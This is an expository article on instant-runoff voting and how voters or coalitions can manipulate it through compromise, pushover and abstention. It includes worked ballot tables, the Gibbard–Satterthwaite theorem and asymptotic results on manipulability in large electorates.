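# Instant-runoff voting and its manipulability by strategic voters in large elections

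## Instant-runoff voting and what counts as manipulating it

Instant-runoff voting (IRV) elects one winner from ballots on which voters rank the candidates. Election officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest first choices, transfer each of that candidate's ballots to the next remaining candidate ranked on it, and repeat until one candidate remains. Australia elects its House of Representatives this way, and Alaska and Maine use it for elections to Congress.

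Under IRV, as under almost any voting rule, a voter can sometimes get a winner she prefers by submitting a ranking that is not her true one. Researchers call this manipulation or strategic voting. IRV has a reputation for resisting it. *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (de Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau, 2026) cites studies of real ballots, simulations and theorems in which IRV is among the most resistant rules. How well IRV resists manipulation in an electorate of millions depends on how manipulation is defined and on which elections are considered when measuring how often it is possible.

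### How the count works

A candidate's first-choice count is the number of ballots that rank that candidate above every other candidate still in the race. IRV proceeds in rounds:

1. Find the first-choice count of every remaining candidate.
2. Eliminate the candidate with the lowest count, using some fixed rule to settle ties.
3. Move each of that candidate's ballots to the highest-ranked candidate on it who is still in the race, and go back to step 1.

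The last candidate left wins. Officials can stop early once someone holds more than half of the ballots, because no later transfer can overturn that lead. Alaska stops at that point, but Australian officials complete the eliminations in every electoral division, partly to produce national statistics on the two main party groups (Australian Electoral Commission, *How the House of Representatives result is determined*). In May 2025 this required 150 full counts, mostly for seats whose results had long been settled (Australian Electoral Commission, *Count update*, 2025).

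Take 100 voters and three candidates, L, M and R, for left, middle and right.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | L | M | R |
| 12 | M | L | R |
| 11 | M | R | L |
| 40 | R | M | L |

The first-choice counts are 37 for L, 23 for M and 40 for R, so M drops out. Of M's 23 ballots, 12 go to L and 11 to R. R beats L by 51 to 49.

Plurality, the rule most American and British voters know, looks only at first choices and elects whoever has the most. Here that is R, with 40. Plurality with runoff keeps the two candidates with the most first choices and elects whichever of them a majority prefers. L and R advance, and R again wins by 51 to 49. (Where this takes the form of two separate election days, voters can change their minds in between. Theorists usually ignore that and read the second round off the same rankings.)

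With three candidates, plurality with runoff and IRV always elect the same winner, because IRV first eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, which leaves the same two finalists. With four or more candidates, the two rules can elect different winners, because transfers from early eliminations can move a candidate who began in third place into the final two. This happened in the Tasmanian division of Denison at the 2010 federal election, which the Australian Electoral Commission uses as its worked example.

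| Candidate | First count | Second count | Third count | Fourth count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson (Labor) | 23,215 | 23,444 | 28,332 | 31,642 |
| Simpkins (Liberal) | 14,688 | 14,786 | 15,835 | – |
| Wilkie (independent) | 13,788 | 14,057 | 20,692 | 33,217 |
| Couser (Green) | 12,312 | 12,572 | – | – |
| Barnes (Socialist Alliance) | 856 | – | – | – |

Andrew Wilkie started third with 21 percent of first preferences, overtook the Liberal, Simpkins, on transfers from the Greens, and then overtook Labor's Jackson on transfers from Simpkins. On the same ballots, plurality would have elected Jackson, and plurality with runoff would have held a final between Jackson and Simpkins. Most opportunities for strategy under IRV arise because the result depends on the order in which candidates are eliminated.

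### Names and places

Australians call IRV preferential voting. ECANZ's *Preferential Voting Systems* explains, on behalf of the Australian and New Zealand electoral authorities, that the stricter form requires voters to number every candidate. Ireland's constitution prescribes the "single transferable vote" (STV) for electing the president. International IDEA's *Electoral system for the president* notes that with one winner this is the alternative vote, another name for IRV. Academic papers often use "STV" to mean IRV.

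Instant-runoff voting is usually called ranked-choice voting in the United States. FairVote, a group that campaigns for the method, listed 17 states, cities and counties due to use it in 2026 in *The 2026 elections and ranked choice voting* (2026). Alaskans voted in November 2026 on whether to abandon it, and about 53.5 percent chose to keep it, according to unofficial results reported in Percival's *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election* (2026). Most of the theory assumes that voters rank every candidate, but Alaskans don't have to, and a ballot stops counting once every candidate ranked on it has been eliminated.

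Critics of the Alaskan system also complain of manipulation, but they mean manipulation by candidates and parties, who change the names on the ballot. Percival describes repeal supporters who pointed to longshot candidates advancing from the primary and stronger ones withdrawing after it. The research on manipulability covers what voters can do with their rankings when the set of candidates is fixed.

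### One voter, or a group

A profile is the list of all voters' rankings in an election. A sincere ballot states the voter's true ranking, and the sincere winner is whoever wins when every ballot is sincere. Individual manipulation occurs when one voter gets a winner she prefers by submitting a false ranking while all other ballots stay fixed.

Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give nearly the smallest possible example of manipulation, using plurality voting. Three voters choose among *a*, *b* and *c*, with ties broken alphabetically. The first votes for *a* and the second for *b*. The third prefers *c*, then *b*, then *a*. If she votes for *c*, all three candidates tie and her least favorite, *a*, wins. If she votes for *b* instead, *b* wins.

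Coalitional manipulation is manipulation by a group of voters. Durand (2026) defines it in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* as follows. Let P be the profile of the voters' true rankings. A rule is coalitionally manipulable at P if another profile Q, with the same voters and candidates, elects a different candidate, and every voter whose ballot differs between P and Q truly prefers the new winner. The coalition can be any size, including a single voter, and its members may submit different false rankings. Everyone else votes sincerely and does not react to the manipulation.

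In the 100-voter election no single voter can gain anything. M trails L by 14 first choices, so one changed ballot cannot save M from elimination, and in the last round every voter who prefers L to R already counts for L. A group has more room. Sixty voters prefer M to R, and if all of them ranked M first, M would win on the first count. For L's 37 supporters this would be a compromise, the tactic of ranking an acceptable candidate above one's favorite. (The other standard tactic under IRV, pushover, lends first choices to a weak rival in the hope of meeting that rival in the last round.)

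M is also the Condorcet winner, meaning the candidate who beats every other in a head-to-head majority comparison. M beats L by 63 to 37 and R by 60 to 40. The argument about the 60 voters applies whenever a Condorcet winner exists and IRV elects someone else. A majority then prefers the Condorcet winner to the person elected, and those voters can change the result by ranking the Condorcet winner first. Even when IRV elects the Condorcet winner, a coalition can sometimes manipulate the election, but not if the winner is of a stronger kind called a Super Condorcet Winner.

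The manipulability rate is the share of profiles, in a model or a data set, in which coalitional manipulation is possible. A profile counts as manipulable regardless of how many voters the coalition needs or how much its members would gain. The rate also does not measure how often people manipulate. Large groups of strangers find it hard to coordinate, and nobody can hold them to an agreement in a secret ballot. De Panafieu and colleagues accept this objection and recommend reading the rate as a measure of regret, meaning how often, after everyone voted sincerely, some group could see from the ballots that they might have done better by voting differently. This is a weaker claim than vulnerability to organized manipulation, and it is much easier to defend for elections with millions of voters.

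### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

No cleverly designed rule gets rid of the problem altogether. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that every significant voting system in which chance plays no role allows strategic voting, and Mark Satterthwaite published the result independently in 1975. In the form that Conitzer and Walsh give, the theorem concerns rules that always name a single winner, with at least three candidates and no restriction on how voters may rank them. Any such rule has at least one of these properties:

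- It is dictatorial: one fixed voter's favorite wins in every profile.
- It is imposing: some candidate cannot win under any profile.
- It is manipulable: in some profile, some voter gains by misreporting her ranking.

IRV has no dictator, and any candidate wins if every voter ranks that candidate first. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a single voter can therefore sometimes manipulate it when there are three or more candidates. Gibbard derived the theorem from a broader result about games, which says that trivial games are the only ones in which every player, whatever their preferences, has a strategy that is best no matter what the others do.

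Each condition matters. With two candidates, majority rule gives voters no reason to misstate their preferences. Rules that use chance can also be strategyproof, but only under severe restrictions. Gibbard showed in 1977 that such a rule must be a lottery over rules, each of which either depends on at most one voter's ballot or allows at most two candidates to win.

A more natural way to avoid manipulation is to restrict voters' preferences. Preferences are single-peaked if the candidates can be placed on a line so that each voter likes candidates less the further they lie from her favorite in either direction. With such preferences, electing the median voter's favorite is immune to manipulation. The 100 voters above have single-peaked preferences, since none of them ranks M last, and the median voter's favorite is M. IRV is still manipulable under this restriction, because the same 60 voters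 can overturn its result.

The theorem gives very little information about any particular election, though. One manipulable profile is enough to satisfy it, and with three candidates and a million voters there are 6 to the power of one million profiles. It doesn't establish how often manipulation is possible, how many voters it takes or how much they gain. The theorem can apply to two rules even if one is manipulable in almost every profile and the other in almost none. Durand sets out to compare rules by how often they are manipulable. *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules* cautions that even then, a ranking of rules depends on how voters behave and on what one measures.

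There is also some disagreement about whether manipulation does harm. Conitzer and Walsh use the word as a technical term and mention work arguing that supporters of democracy need not worry about it, but they make a fairly persuasive case that it does harm. A well-liked candidate can lose merely because voters expect her to, and since her supporters voted for someone else, nobody learns how popular she was. Poorly informed voters cast less effective ballots than well-informed ones. Everybody also puts effort into tactics that would be unnecessary if nobody used them.

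### Random electorates and recorded ballots

How often manipulation is possible depends on how likely each profile is. For a small committee, a computer can at least check every case. But a million voters can divide among the six rankings of three candidates in about 8 × 10²⁷ ways, and a country holds only one such election every few years. Researchers therefore use a probability model of the electorate or ballots from past elections.

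The standard model is Impartial Culture. Each voter independently draws a ranking, and all rankings are equally likely. *Bayesian Vote Manipulation (2012)* calls it by far the most common model in the field. The main alternative, Impartial Anonymous Culture, ignores who cast which ballot and makes every tally of rankings equally likely. Pritchard and Wilson, in *Impartial-culture asymptotics*, write a three-candidate tally as six numbers that add up to the number of voters. In the order LMR, LRM, MLR, MRL, RLM, RML, the 100-voter election is (37, 0, 12, 11, 0, 40). With n voters and m candidates the number of possible tallies is the binomial coefficient

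C(m! + n − 1, n),

which *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences (2015)* also uses. For 100 voters and three candidates it comes to 96,560,646.

With two voters and three candidates, Impartial Culture has 36 equally likely pairs of rankings. The voters agree completely in 6 of them, a probability of 1/6. Impartial Anonymous Culture has 21 equally likely tallies, 6 of which show complete agreement, a probability of 2/7. Impartial Anonymous Culture makes lopsided electorates more common. One can picture both models with an urn that holds one copy of each ranking, as in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation? (2010)*. Each voter draws a ranking and puts it back, which gives Impartial Culture. If each voter also adds one extra copy of the ranking just drawn, later voters are more likely to resemble earlier ones, and the result is Impartial Anonymous Culture.

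The 100-voter election has a probability of about one in 97 million under Impartial Anonymous Culture and less than one in 10²⁷ under Impartial Culture. The difference between the models widens as the electorate grows. With a million voters and three candidates, Impartial Culture gives each candidate about 333,333 first choices with a standard deviation of about 470, so every large election is a near-tie in percentage terms. Under Impartial Anonymous Culture, the standard deviation of a candidate's first-choice share stays near 18 percentage points however many people vote.

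Impartial Culture does not resemble real elections. Under the model, each of the five Denison candidates would have received almost exactly 20 percent of first choices, but their actual shares ranged from 1.3 to 35.8 percent. De Panafieu and colleagues call the model unrealistic but study it because many researchers regard it as a worst case for several properties of voting rules. A low manipulability rate under Impartial Culture is therefore more informative than a high one, which may result only from the artificial closeness of the race.

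Theorists then usually let the number of voters grow without limit. Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, justifies this on the grounds that it makes the mathematics tractable and that public elections are large. He also checks how fast finite electorates approach the limit, since a result about the limit is of little use if it only holds for electorates far larger than any real one. He compares his approach to the Ising model of magnetism, which is unrealistic about microscopic detail but still explains why magnetic metals change state abruptly.

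Recorded ballots avoid the arbitrary probabilities and preserve the correlations between voters that simple models leave out. But few large elections have published rankings, voters often leave lower places blank, and the ranking a voter submits may differ from her true preferences. Anyone who computes a manipulability rate from these ballots has to treat the rankings as sincere, including those of voters who were already voting strategically.

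## How elimination by first choices rewards a false ranking

At each stage of an IRV count, a ballot counts only for its highest-ranked remaining candidate. Lower rankings matter only if that candidate is eliminated, which never happens on many ballots. In the 100-voter election with L, M and R, the Condorcet winner M has only 23 first choices and is eliminated before the 77 ballots that rank M second can count for M.

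Woodall (1994), in *Properties of Preferential Election Rules*, sees this as a difference in philosophy between IRV and rules that always elect a Condorcet winner. IRV keeps each vote with a candidate near the top of the ballot as far as possible. In his example, 30 percent of the voters rank *c* first, *b* second and *a* third. Their preference for *b* over *a* gives *b* a majority over *a*, but IRV eliminates *b* before *c*, so that preference is never counted and *a* wins.

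In each round, a ballot affects who is eliminated only through its highest-ranked remaining candidate. A voter who would gain from a different order of elimination can try to bring it about by ranking a different candidate first.

### Compromise

R's victory in that election is the worst outcome for L's 37 supporters. Suppose 8 of them put M first and L second.

| Candidate | Sincere, first count | Sincere, last round | With 8 false ballots, first count | With 8 false ballots, last round |
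|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 37 | 49 | 29 | – |
| M | 23 | – | 31 | 60 |
| R | 40 | 51 | 40 | 40 |

If eight of the 37 L voters falsely rank M first, L drops out, the remaining 29 L ballots pass to M, and M wins. L led M by 14 first choices, and each false ballot closes that gap by two because it takes a vote from L and gives one to M. Seven false ballots would tie the two for last place, and eight are enough to eliminate L. M would still win if more L voters did the same, even all 37.

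This is the familiar tactic of voting for the lesser evil. Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, notes that whenever IRV is vulnerable to it, plurality is too. The reverse is not true. A supporter of a very small party may have to abandon it under plurality to influence the result, whereas under IRV her ballot transfers to her next choice when the party's candidate is eliminated. The compromise in the table applies to supporters of a candidate who can reach the final round but not win it.

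### Pushover

In pushover, voters raise a candidate they expect to defeat. Take another 100 voters.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A | B | C |
| 25 | A | C | B |
| 4 | B | A | C |
| 22 | B | C | A |
| 15 | C | A | B |
| 14 | C | B | A |

The first-choice counts are 45 for A, 26 for B and 29 for C. B is eliminated, 4 of B's ballots go to A and 22 to C, and C beats A by 51 to 49. A would have beaten B by 60 to 40, and B trailed C by only 3 first choices. A's supporters would therefore like some of them to rank B first, A second and C third, though the result depends on how many do so.

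| False ballots | A | B | C | Drops out first | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 26 | 29 | B | C beats A, 51 to 49 |
| 3 | 42 | 29 | 29 | B or C, by tie-break | – |
| 4 | 41 | 30 | 29 | C | A beats B, 56 to 44 |
| 9 | 36 | 35 | 29 | C | A beats B, 51 to 49 |
| 10 | 35 | 36 | 29 | C | A and B tie, 50 each |
| 11 | 34 | 37 | 29 | C | B beats A, 51 to 49 |

The plan works with 4 to 9 false ballots. The upper limit exists because each false ballot counts for B as long as B is in the race, including the last round against A, and so cuts A's 20-vote lead over B by two. When Green-Armytage programmed a computer to search for manipulations of IRV, he had to keep each strategic vote with its candidate until that candidate was eliminated.

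In general, write *a*, *b* and *c* for the three first-choice counts, *t* for the number of C's ballots that rank A second, and *n* for the number of voters. If *k* of A's supporters put B first, C must finish below both B and A, and A must then win a majority against B:

- b + k > c
- a − k > c
- a − k + t > n/2

So *k* must be greater than c − b and less than both a − c and a + t − n/2. In the example, *k* must be greater than 3 and less than 10.

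With only one or two false ballots, B is still eliminated, those ballots transfer back to A, and C wins as before. With 11 to 15, B wins, which is the worst result for the 25 voters who rank B last. The 20 who rank B second still prefer B to C, so for them the ballot B, A, C also works as a compromise.

Whether that election counts as a compromise failure depends on the definition. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) counts an election as a compromise failure if any set of voters could elect a candidate they prefer by moving that candidate to first place. The election meets this definition because B wins if 11 of the 20 voters who rank A first and B second raise B. It fails Green-Armytage's test, which moves the candidate up on every ballot that ranks that candidate above the winner. If all 20 voters raise B, A is left with 25 first choices and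 drops out, A's remaining ballots go to C, and C beats B by 54 to 46.

C beats both A and B head to head and so is the Condorcet winner, but a few false ballots can overturn the result.

### Monotonicity failure

The table, read from the bottom up, shows an upward monotonicity failure, in which a winner loses by gaining support. If the four ballots marked B, A, C are sincere, A has 41 first choices, B has 30 and C has 29, and A wins. But if those four voters come to like A better before election day and move A from second place to first, A loses to C, even though nothing else has changed. The reverse change is a downward failure, in which a losing A wins when four supporters lower A to second place.

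*The Australian Vote* (2025) explains that more support never hurts a candidate in the last round itself. But when A takes votes from B, B can fall below C, so that A faces C instead of B in the last round.

With three candidates, every downward failure is an opportunity for pushover. Lowering A from second place to third cannot help A, because officials use the order of a voter's second and third choices only in the last round. The change that makes A win must therefore come from voters who rank A first, and those voters want A to win. An upward failure is a useful tactic only for voters who prefer the new winner to the old one. The four voters here rank C last, so they would gain nothing by falsely raising A. But the failure shows that a neighboring profile, in which they sincerely rank A first, is open to pushover.

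According to *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (2025), Miller, and separately Ornstein and Norman, described the three-candidate profiles in which these failures occur. Critics have long cited such failures as arguments against the system. Woodall mentions that the Plant Report, a British inquiry into electoral systems, rejected the single transferable vote ostensibly because of these and related anomalies.

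Graham-Squire and McCune wrote in 2022 that it is hard to believe voters would vote insincerely to exploit these failures. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) replies that a failure can happen without anyone planning it, because a debate, an endorsement or a scandal can move the same votes. This is a good reply if the complaint is that IRV responds perversely to public opinion, but it does not make the pushover strategy any easier to organize.

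### Why the last round is safe

A voter cannot gain in the last round by falsely reversing the order of the two finalists, because each ballot counts for whichever finalist it ranks higher. If the finalists are X and W, a voter who prefers X already helps X by ranking X above W, and reversing them would only help W.

To succeed, a manipulation of instant-runoff voting must change which two candidates reach the last round. Suppose a group of voters who all prefer X to the sincere winner W tries to elect X. If X and W are the finalists when everyone votes sincerely, every member's ballot already counts for X in the last round, and X still loses. With the same finalists, no false ranking by the group can add to X's total.

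Suppose instead that X would not reach the last round if everyone voted sincerely, but the group brings X there to face W. X again gets no more votes from the group than sincere ballots would give, and everyone else votes sincerely, so X can win only if a real majority prefers X to W. L's supporters do this when they compromise for M.

So when W is the Condorcet winner, manipulators have to eliminate W before the last round, as A's supporters do to C. Green-Armytage uses this to show that a Condorcet winner with more than a third of the first choices wins under IRV, and that no coalition can change the result. Voters who rank W first have no reason to join a coalition against W, so W keeps more than a third of the votes in every round. Every round before the last has at least three candidates, and the one with the fewest votes cannot have more than a third. W therefore reaches the last round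 and, as the Condorcet winner, wins it.

In the pushover example, C has 29 of 100 first choices. With 34 and the same head-to-head majorities, C would be safe. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the notion of a Super Condorcet Winner extends the idea to candidates in larger fields who start with less than a third of first choices.

### Why burying does not work

Under IRV, how a voter ranks the candidates below a given candidate also cannot affect whether that candidate wins. Lieberman and Jones (2026), in *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections*, prove this for the single transferable vote with any number of winners. A ballot moves past a candidate only after that candidate has been elected or eliminated, so changes lower on the ballot come too late to affect that candidate. Under IRV, if the candidate is never eliminated, those changes affect nobody. The 40 voters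 who rank R first could reorder L and M without changing the count.

Two properties follow, which Woodall named later-no-harm and later-no-help. Adding a lower choice to a ballot cannot hurt a candidate already listed on it (later-no-harm) or help one (later-no-help). Narodytska and Walsh (2014) argue in *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting* that allowing voters to leave candidates off their ballots does not change when strategic voting is possible under the single transferable vote. This is because, if an incomplete false ballot helps to elect X, the voter can complete it by adding X at the end or, if X is already listed, by filling in names below X, which will not be counted.

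With three candidates, a voter who keeps her favorite first can only swap the other two. Officials use the order of those two only in the last round, where the swap cannot help her. At least one manipulator must therefore rank another candidate above her true favorite. Lieberman and Jones call a gain of this kind favorite betrayal, and every rule they examine permits it, including the single transferable vote.

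These protections rule out burying, the tactic of ranking a strong rival falsely low. Burying can work under the Borda count, which with three candidates gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. Green-Armytage gives an example with candidates P on the right, Q left of center and S further to the left.

| Percent of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
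|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | P | Q | S |
| 24 | Q | P | S |
| 24 | Q | S | P |
| 3 | S | Q | P |

Per hundred voters, Q wins under Borda with 148 points to 122 for P and 30 for S. If P's supporters all move Q to the bottom, Q falls to 99, S rises to 79, and P wins with a score that is still 122. To take points from Q, P's supporters give them to S, whom they like least.

Under IRV the same move does nothing. S is eliminated, Q beats P by 51 to 49, and officials never look past P on those 49 ballots. Green-Armytage (2011), in an earlier version of *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, gives the general proof. A sincere voter ranks everyone she prefers to W above W. By the time officials reach W on her ballot, all those candidates have been eliminated, so moving W lower cannot bring any of them back.

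Under the single transferable vote, a voter can name a second choice without endangering her first. Supporters of the method value this property highly, but according to Woodall, the philosopher Michael Dummett called it "quite unreasonable".

In *Monotonicity and Single-Seat Election Rules*, Woodall (1996) proves that no rule satisfying later-no-harm, later-no-help and a majority condition can be fully monotonic or guarantee that voters are never worse off for having voted. The majority condition requires that when more than half the voters rank the same set of candidates above all others, someone from that set wins. Plurality avoids these problems only because it fails the majority condition. A reformer who wants to eliminate IRV's monotonicity failures while keeping majority rule must therefore give up some of the protection that later-no-harm and later-no-help provide for higher choices.

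### Lower ranks with four or more candidates

Later-no-harm means that the lower rankings on a ballot cannot hurt a candidate ranked above them, but it does not protect the lower-ranked candidates. Once a voter's favorite is eliminated, her ballot counts for her second choice just as a first choice would, and with four or more candidates it may still affect later eliminations.

In a version of the pushover example with a fourth candidate, D, ten of the 45 voters who ranked A first now rank D first and A second, and everyone else ranks D last. The first count is 35 for A, 26 for B, 29 for C and 10 for D. D is eliminated, the ten ballots pass to A, and the count continues as before, with C beating A by 51 to 49.

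If 4 to 9 of D's supporters rank B second instead of A, the totals after D is eliminated match those in the earlier table, and A wins. Every voter still ranks her true favorite first, but the false second choices decide whether B or C is eliminated next. Compromise can work from second place in the same way. So the advice that voters can safely put their favorite first is correct for this group, but the rest of their ranking is still open to strategy.

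### Gaining by staying at home

Some voters can get a better result by not voting. In the election with L, M and R, suppose 15 of L's supporters stay home. L then has 22 first choices to M's 23 and is eliminated. L's 22 ballots pass to M, who beats R by 45 to 40. The 15 who stayed home prefer M to R, so they are better off than if they had voted.

*The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences* (Mohsin, 2026) defines the group no-show paradox as a case in which a set of voters who all prefer *b* to the winner *a* would get *b* elected by abstaining. Nobody in the group submits a false ranking, so abstention is not manipulation under Durand's definition, which keeps the set of voters fixed.

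Abstaining is less effective than compromising. Each L voter who abstains reduces L's lead over M by one, whereas each who compromises reduces it by two, so eliminating L takes 15 abstentions but only 8 false ballots. Abstainers also can't support M against R in the last round. If 20 abstain, M and R tie at 40, and if more than 20 abstain, R wins. M therefore wins if 15 to 19 L voters abstain, or if 8 to 37 compromise.

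Whenever a group can gain by abstaining under IRV, it can also gain by voting falsely. Suppose *b* wins when the group abstains. If its members instead vote with *b* at the top of every ballot, their votes add only to *b*'s total in each round, so the other candidates drop out in the same order and *b* still wins. Woodall lists this among the few monotonicity properties that IRV has. A profile with a no-show paradox therefore always counts as manipulable, although the paradox involves no false ballots.

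His smallest example shows how closely these failures are related. Ten voters rank *a* then *b*, eight rank *b*, *c*, *a*, and seven rank *c* then *a*. Candidate *c* is eliminated and *a* wins by 17 to 8. If two of the eight stay at home, *b* is eliminated instead and *c*, whom they prefer to *a*, wins. If the same two voters move *a* to first place, *c* also wins, so *a* loses by gaining their support, and this upward failure does give them a tactic. Compromise needs only one voter, where abstention needs two, because a single one of the eight who puts *c* first leaves *b* with 7 votes to *c*'s 8, and *c* wins.

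Mohsin focuses on elections in which candidates and voters lie along a line. In these elections, a rule that elects the Condorcet winner cannot produce the paradox. If voters who prefer *b* to the winner *a* stay home, *a*'s majority over *b* grows. A Condorcet winner still exists, but it cannot be *b*.

IRV has no such protection, and the voters with the most reason to abstain are often near the ends of the line. In an election with five candidates numbered from left to right, candidate 3 might win after candidate 2 is eliminated early. If enough far-left voters abstain, candidate 1 is eliminated first and candidate 2 gains the remaining left-wing votes. Candidate 2 may then outlast candidate 3 and win, which the abstainers prefer. L's supporters are in much the same position with only three candidates.

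### What each tactic demands

A compromise takes little organization. The compromisers all cast the same ballot, a public appeal can recruit them, and in the election with L, M and R there is no danger of recruiting too many. L's supporters do need to predict correctly that L would lose to R and that M would beat R. The first prediction is hard to make in a close race. If two more of M's supporters had preferred L to R, L would have won by 51 to 49 under sincere voting, and the eight compromisers would have elected M instead of their own favorite.

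When no majority prefers the compromise candidate to the sincere winner, the tactic can fail if too many voters use it. The 20 voters who rank A first and B second can elect B, but only if some of them vote sincerely.

Pushover works only if some of A's supporters still rank A first, since A has to survive elimination and then win. People with identical preferences must therefore cast different ballots. They also need to know the gap between B and C and how A would likely do against each of them. A public appeal for A's supporters to rank B first could fail if too many of them followed it.

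A's supporters can partly coordinate by randomizing their votes. If each of the 45 independently votes B, A, C with probability one in seven, the number of false ballots falls within the required range of 4 to 9 about 80 percent of the time, and B wins about 5 percent of the time. With a million voters in the same proportions, the plan requires between 30,001 and 99,999 false ballots from A's 450,000 supporters. The same method would produce about 64,000, with a standard deviation of only about 235. Random variation in the number of false ballots is therefore almost negligible in a large electorate, and the serious obstacles are estimating the vote shares correctly and persuading supporters to take part. An error of a few percentage points in the polls could ruin the plan even if supporters followed it faithfully.

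Abstention requires less knowledge in one respect, because the voter need not decide which candidate to raise. Mohsin simulated 10,000 electorates with five candidates at fixed, evenly spaced positions and tested the effect of small groups abstaining. When three voters with the ranking 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 abstained, they got a better winner in 14.1 percent of the electorates that contained such a group and a worse one in 1.2 percent. For three voters with the ranking 3, 2, 4, 1, 5, the winner was better in 2.0 percent and worse in 16.6 percent. Abstaining usually changes nothing, but it can therefore be a favorable gamble for voters who know only the candidates' positions and the general spread of voters.

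Green-Armytage tested how often a simple plan is enough to manipulate an election. Everyone who prefers a challenger to the sincere winner ranks the challenger first and the winner last. Under IRV, ranking the winner last has no effect, so the plan amounts to all these voters compromising at once. Among manipulable elections, it succeeded in 64 percent when he placed voters and candidates at random in a space of political issues, 77 percent under Impartial Culture, and 60 percent when he built the contests from American survey data. For every other rule he tested except the two-round runoff, the plan worked in more than 90 percent of manipulable elections.

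He suggests that many of the remaining IRV cases require pushover. Some may also be partial compromises, like the one for B, which his test cannot detect. In either case, a substantial share of the opportunities counted in IRV's manipulability rate would require voters to divide their ballots deliberately, which is much harder for a campaign to arrange than asking everyone to support the same second choice.

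## One voter or a fixed group as the electorate grows

In a committee of nine, one member can carry out the compromise from the election with L, M and R alone.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | L | M | R |
| 1 | M | L | R |
| 1 | M | R | L |
| 4 | R | M | L |

L has 3 first choices, M has 2 and R has 4. M drops out, each finalist gains one of M's ballots, and R beats L by 5 to 4. If one of L's supporters, who prefers M to R, ranks M first instead, L has 2 first choices and M has 3. L then drops out and M beats R by 5 to 4.

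If each member is replaced by 1,000 voters with the same ranking, L leads M by 1,000 first choices, and each false ballot closes the gap by two. With 500 false ballots L and M tie for last place, so L's supporters need 501 to be sure of eliminating L. In an electorate of 999,999 with the same proportions, they need 55,556. The coalition's share of the electorate approaches one eighteenth, or about 5.6 percent, so the number of voters it needs grows in proportion to the electorate, and one voter acting alone cannot change the result.

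Copying a committee keeps the percentages fixed. If larger electorates tended to be more evenly divided, a lone voter might keep some influence. The amount would depend on how fast the vote gaps between candidates grow, which varies with the model of the electorate.

### Near-ties under Impartial Culture

Under Impartial Culture with three candidates, each ballot adds one to L's first-choice lead over M with probability 1/3, subtracts one with probability 1/3, and otherwise leaves it alone. The lead therefore averages zero and has a variance of 2/3 per ballot. With n voters its standard deviation is √(2n/3), or about 0.82√n. For large n the lead follows a normal curve closely, and the chance of an exact tie is the height of that curve at its center:

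1/√(2π × 2n/3) = √(3/(4πn)) ≈ 0.49/√n.

| Voters | Standard deviation of L's lead over M | Chance that L and M tie |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 82 | 0.49% |
| 1,000,000 | 816 | 0.049% |

Multiplying the number of voters by a hundred makes a tie only ten times less likely. *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules* describes the same pattern for every rule that awards points by rank. As the number of voters, n, increases, scores grow like n, the differences between them grow like √n, and exact ties become rarer.

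A lone voter can exploit a tie under IRV only if it is for last place and the two possible finals would produce different winners. With three candidates and n voters, each pair ties with probability about 0.49/√n, and the third candidate is ahead of the tied pair about half the time. The chance of a tie for last place is therefore about (3 × 0.49/2)/√n ≈ 0.73/√n, or one in 1,400 with a million voters. Requiring different winners lowers this chance by a constant factor, and counting leads of one or two votes, which a single false ballot can also overturn, raises it by another, but it still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

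A group of k compromisers can overturn a lead of nearly 2k votes. While k is much smaller than √n, the chance that the lead is small enough to overturn grows roughly in proportion to k. Among a million voters, 100 compromisers can close a gap of 200 votes, and L and M are that close in about 19 percent of elections. A thousand can close a gap of 2,000, which is enough in nearly 99 percent. Once k exceeds a few times √n, the lead is almost always small enough to overturn, but the group still benefits only if its members prefer the new winner.

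### Pattanaik's conjecture and the search for a lower bound

The economist Prasanta Pattanaik conjectured in 1975 that a single voter would have fewer chances to vote strategically as the electorate grew. In 1978 he wrote that if such voting was unlikely enough, "one need not be unduly worried about the existence of the possibility" (quoted in Slinko, *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances*).

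Pazner and Wesley confirmed the conjecture for plurality in 1978. They showed that under Impartial Culture the share of profiles that one voter can manipulate tends to zero as the electorate grows, and noted that the same holds for groups of size n^α with α below 1/2. A year later Peleg extended this to all rules that award points by rank and to any group that grows more slowly than √n. IRV does not award points by rank, because officials recount first choices after each elimination.

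*On asymptotic strategy-proofness of the plurality and the run-off rules* (Slinko 2002) proves that the manipulable share under plurality with runoff is at most K/√n, for a constant K independent of n. This bound also covers IRV with three candidates, because the two rules always elect the same winner in that case. *On Asymptotic Strategy-Proofness of Classical Social Choice Rules* (Slinko 2000) gives an upper bound of the same order for all the classical rules. Slinko also proved a lower bound of order 1/√n for plurality, but not for the runoff rule. No one had ruled out the possibility that one voter's opportunities to manipulate IRV were far rarer than 1/√n.

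Several mathematicians then looked for a lower bound on manipulability that would apply to almost any rule. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees at least one manipulable profile, and a quantitative version guarantees a minimum share of them. In *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) draw all the voters' rankings at random, then replace one voter's ballot with another random ranking. The manipulation succeeds if that voter prefers the new result. For a three-candidate rule that treats the candidates alike, the success probabilities of all n voters add up to at least a constant times ε², where ε measures how far the rule is from a dictatorship and from electing only two of the candidates. For a fixed ε, a random lie by a randomly chosen voter therefore succeeds with probability of at least order 1/n.

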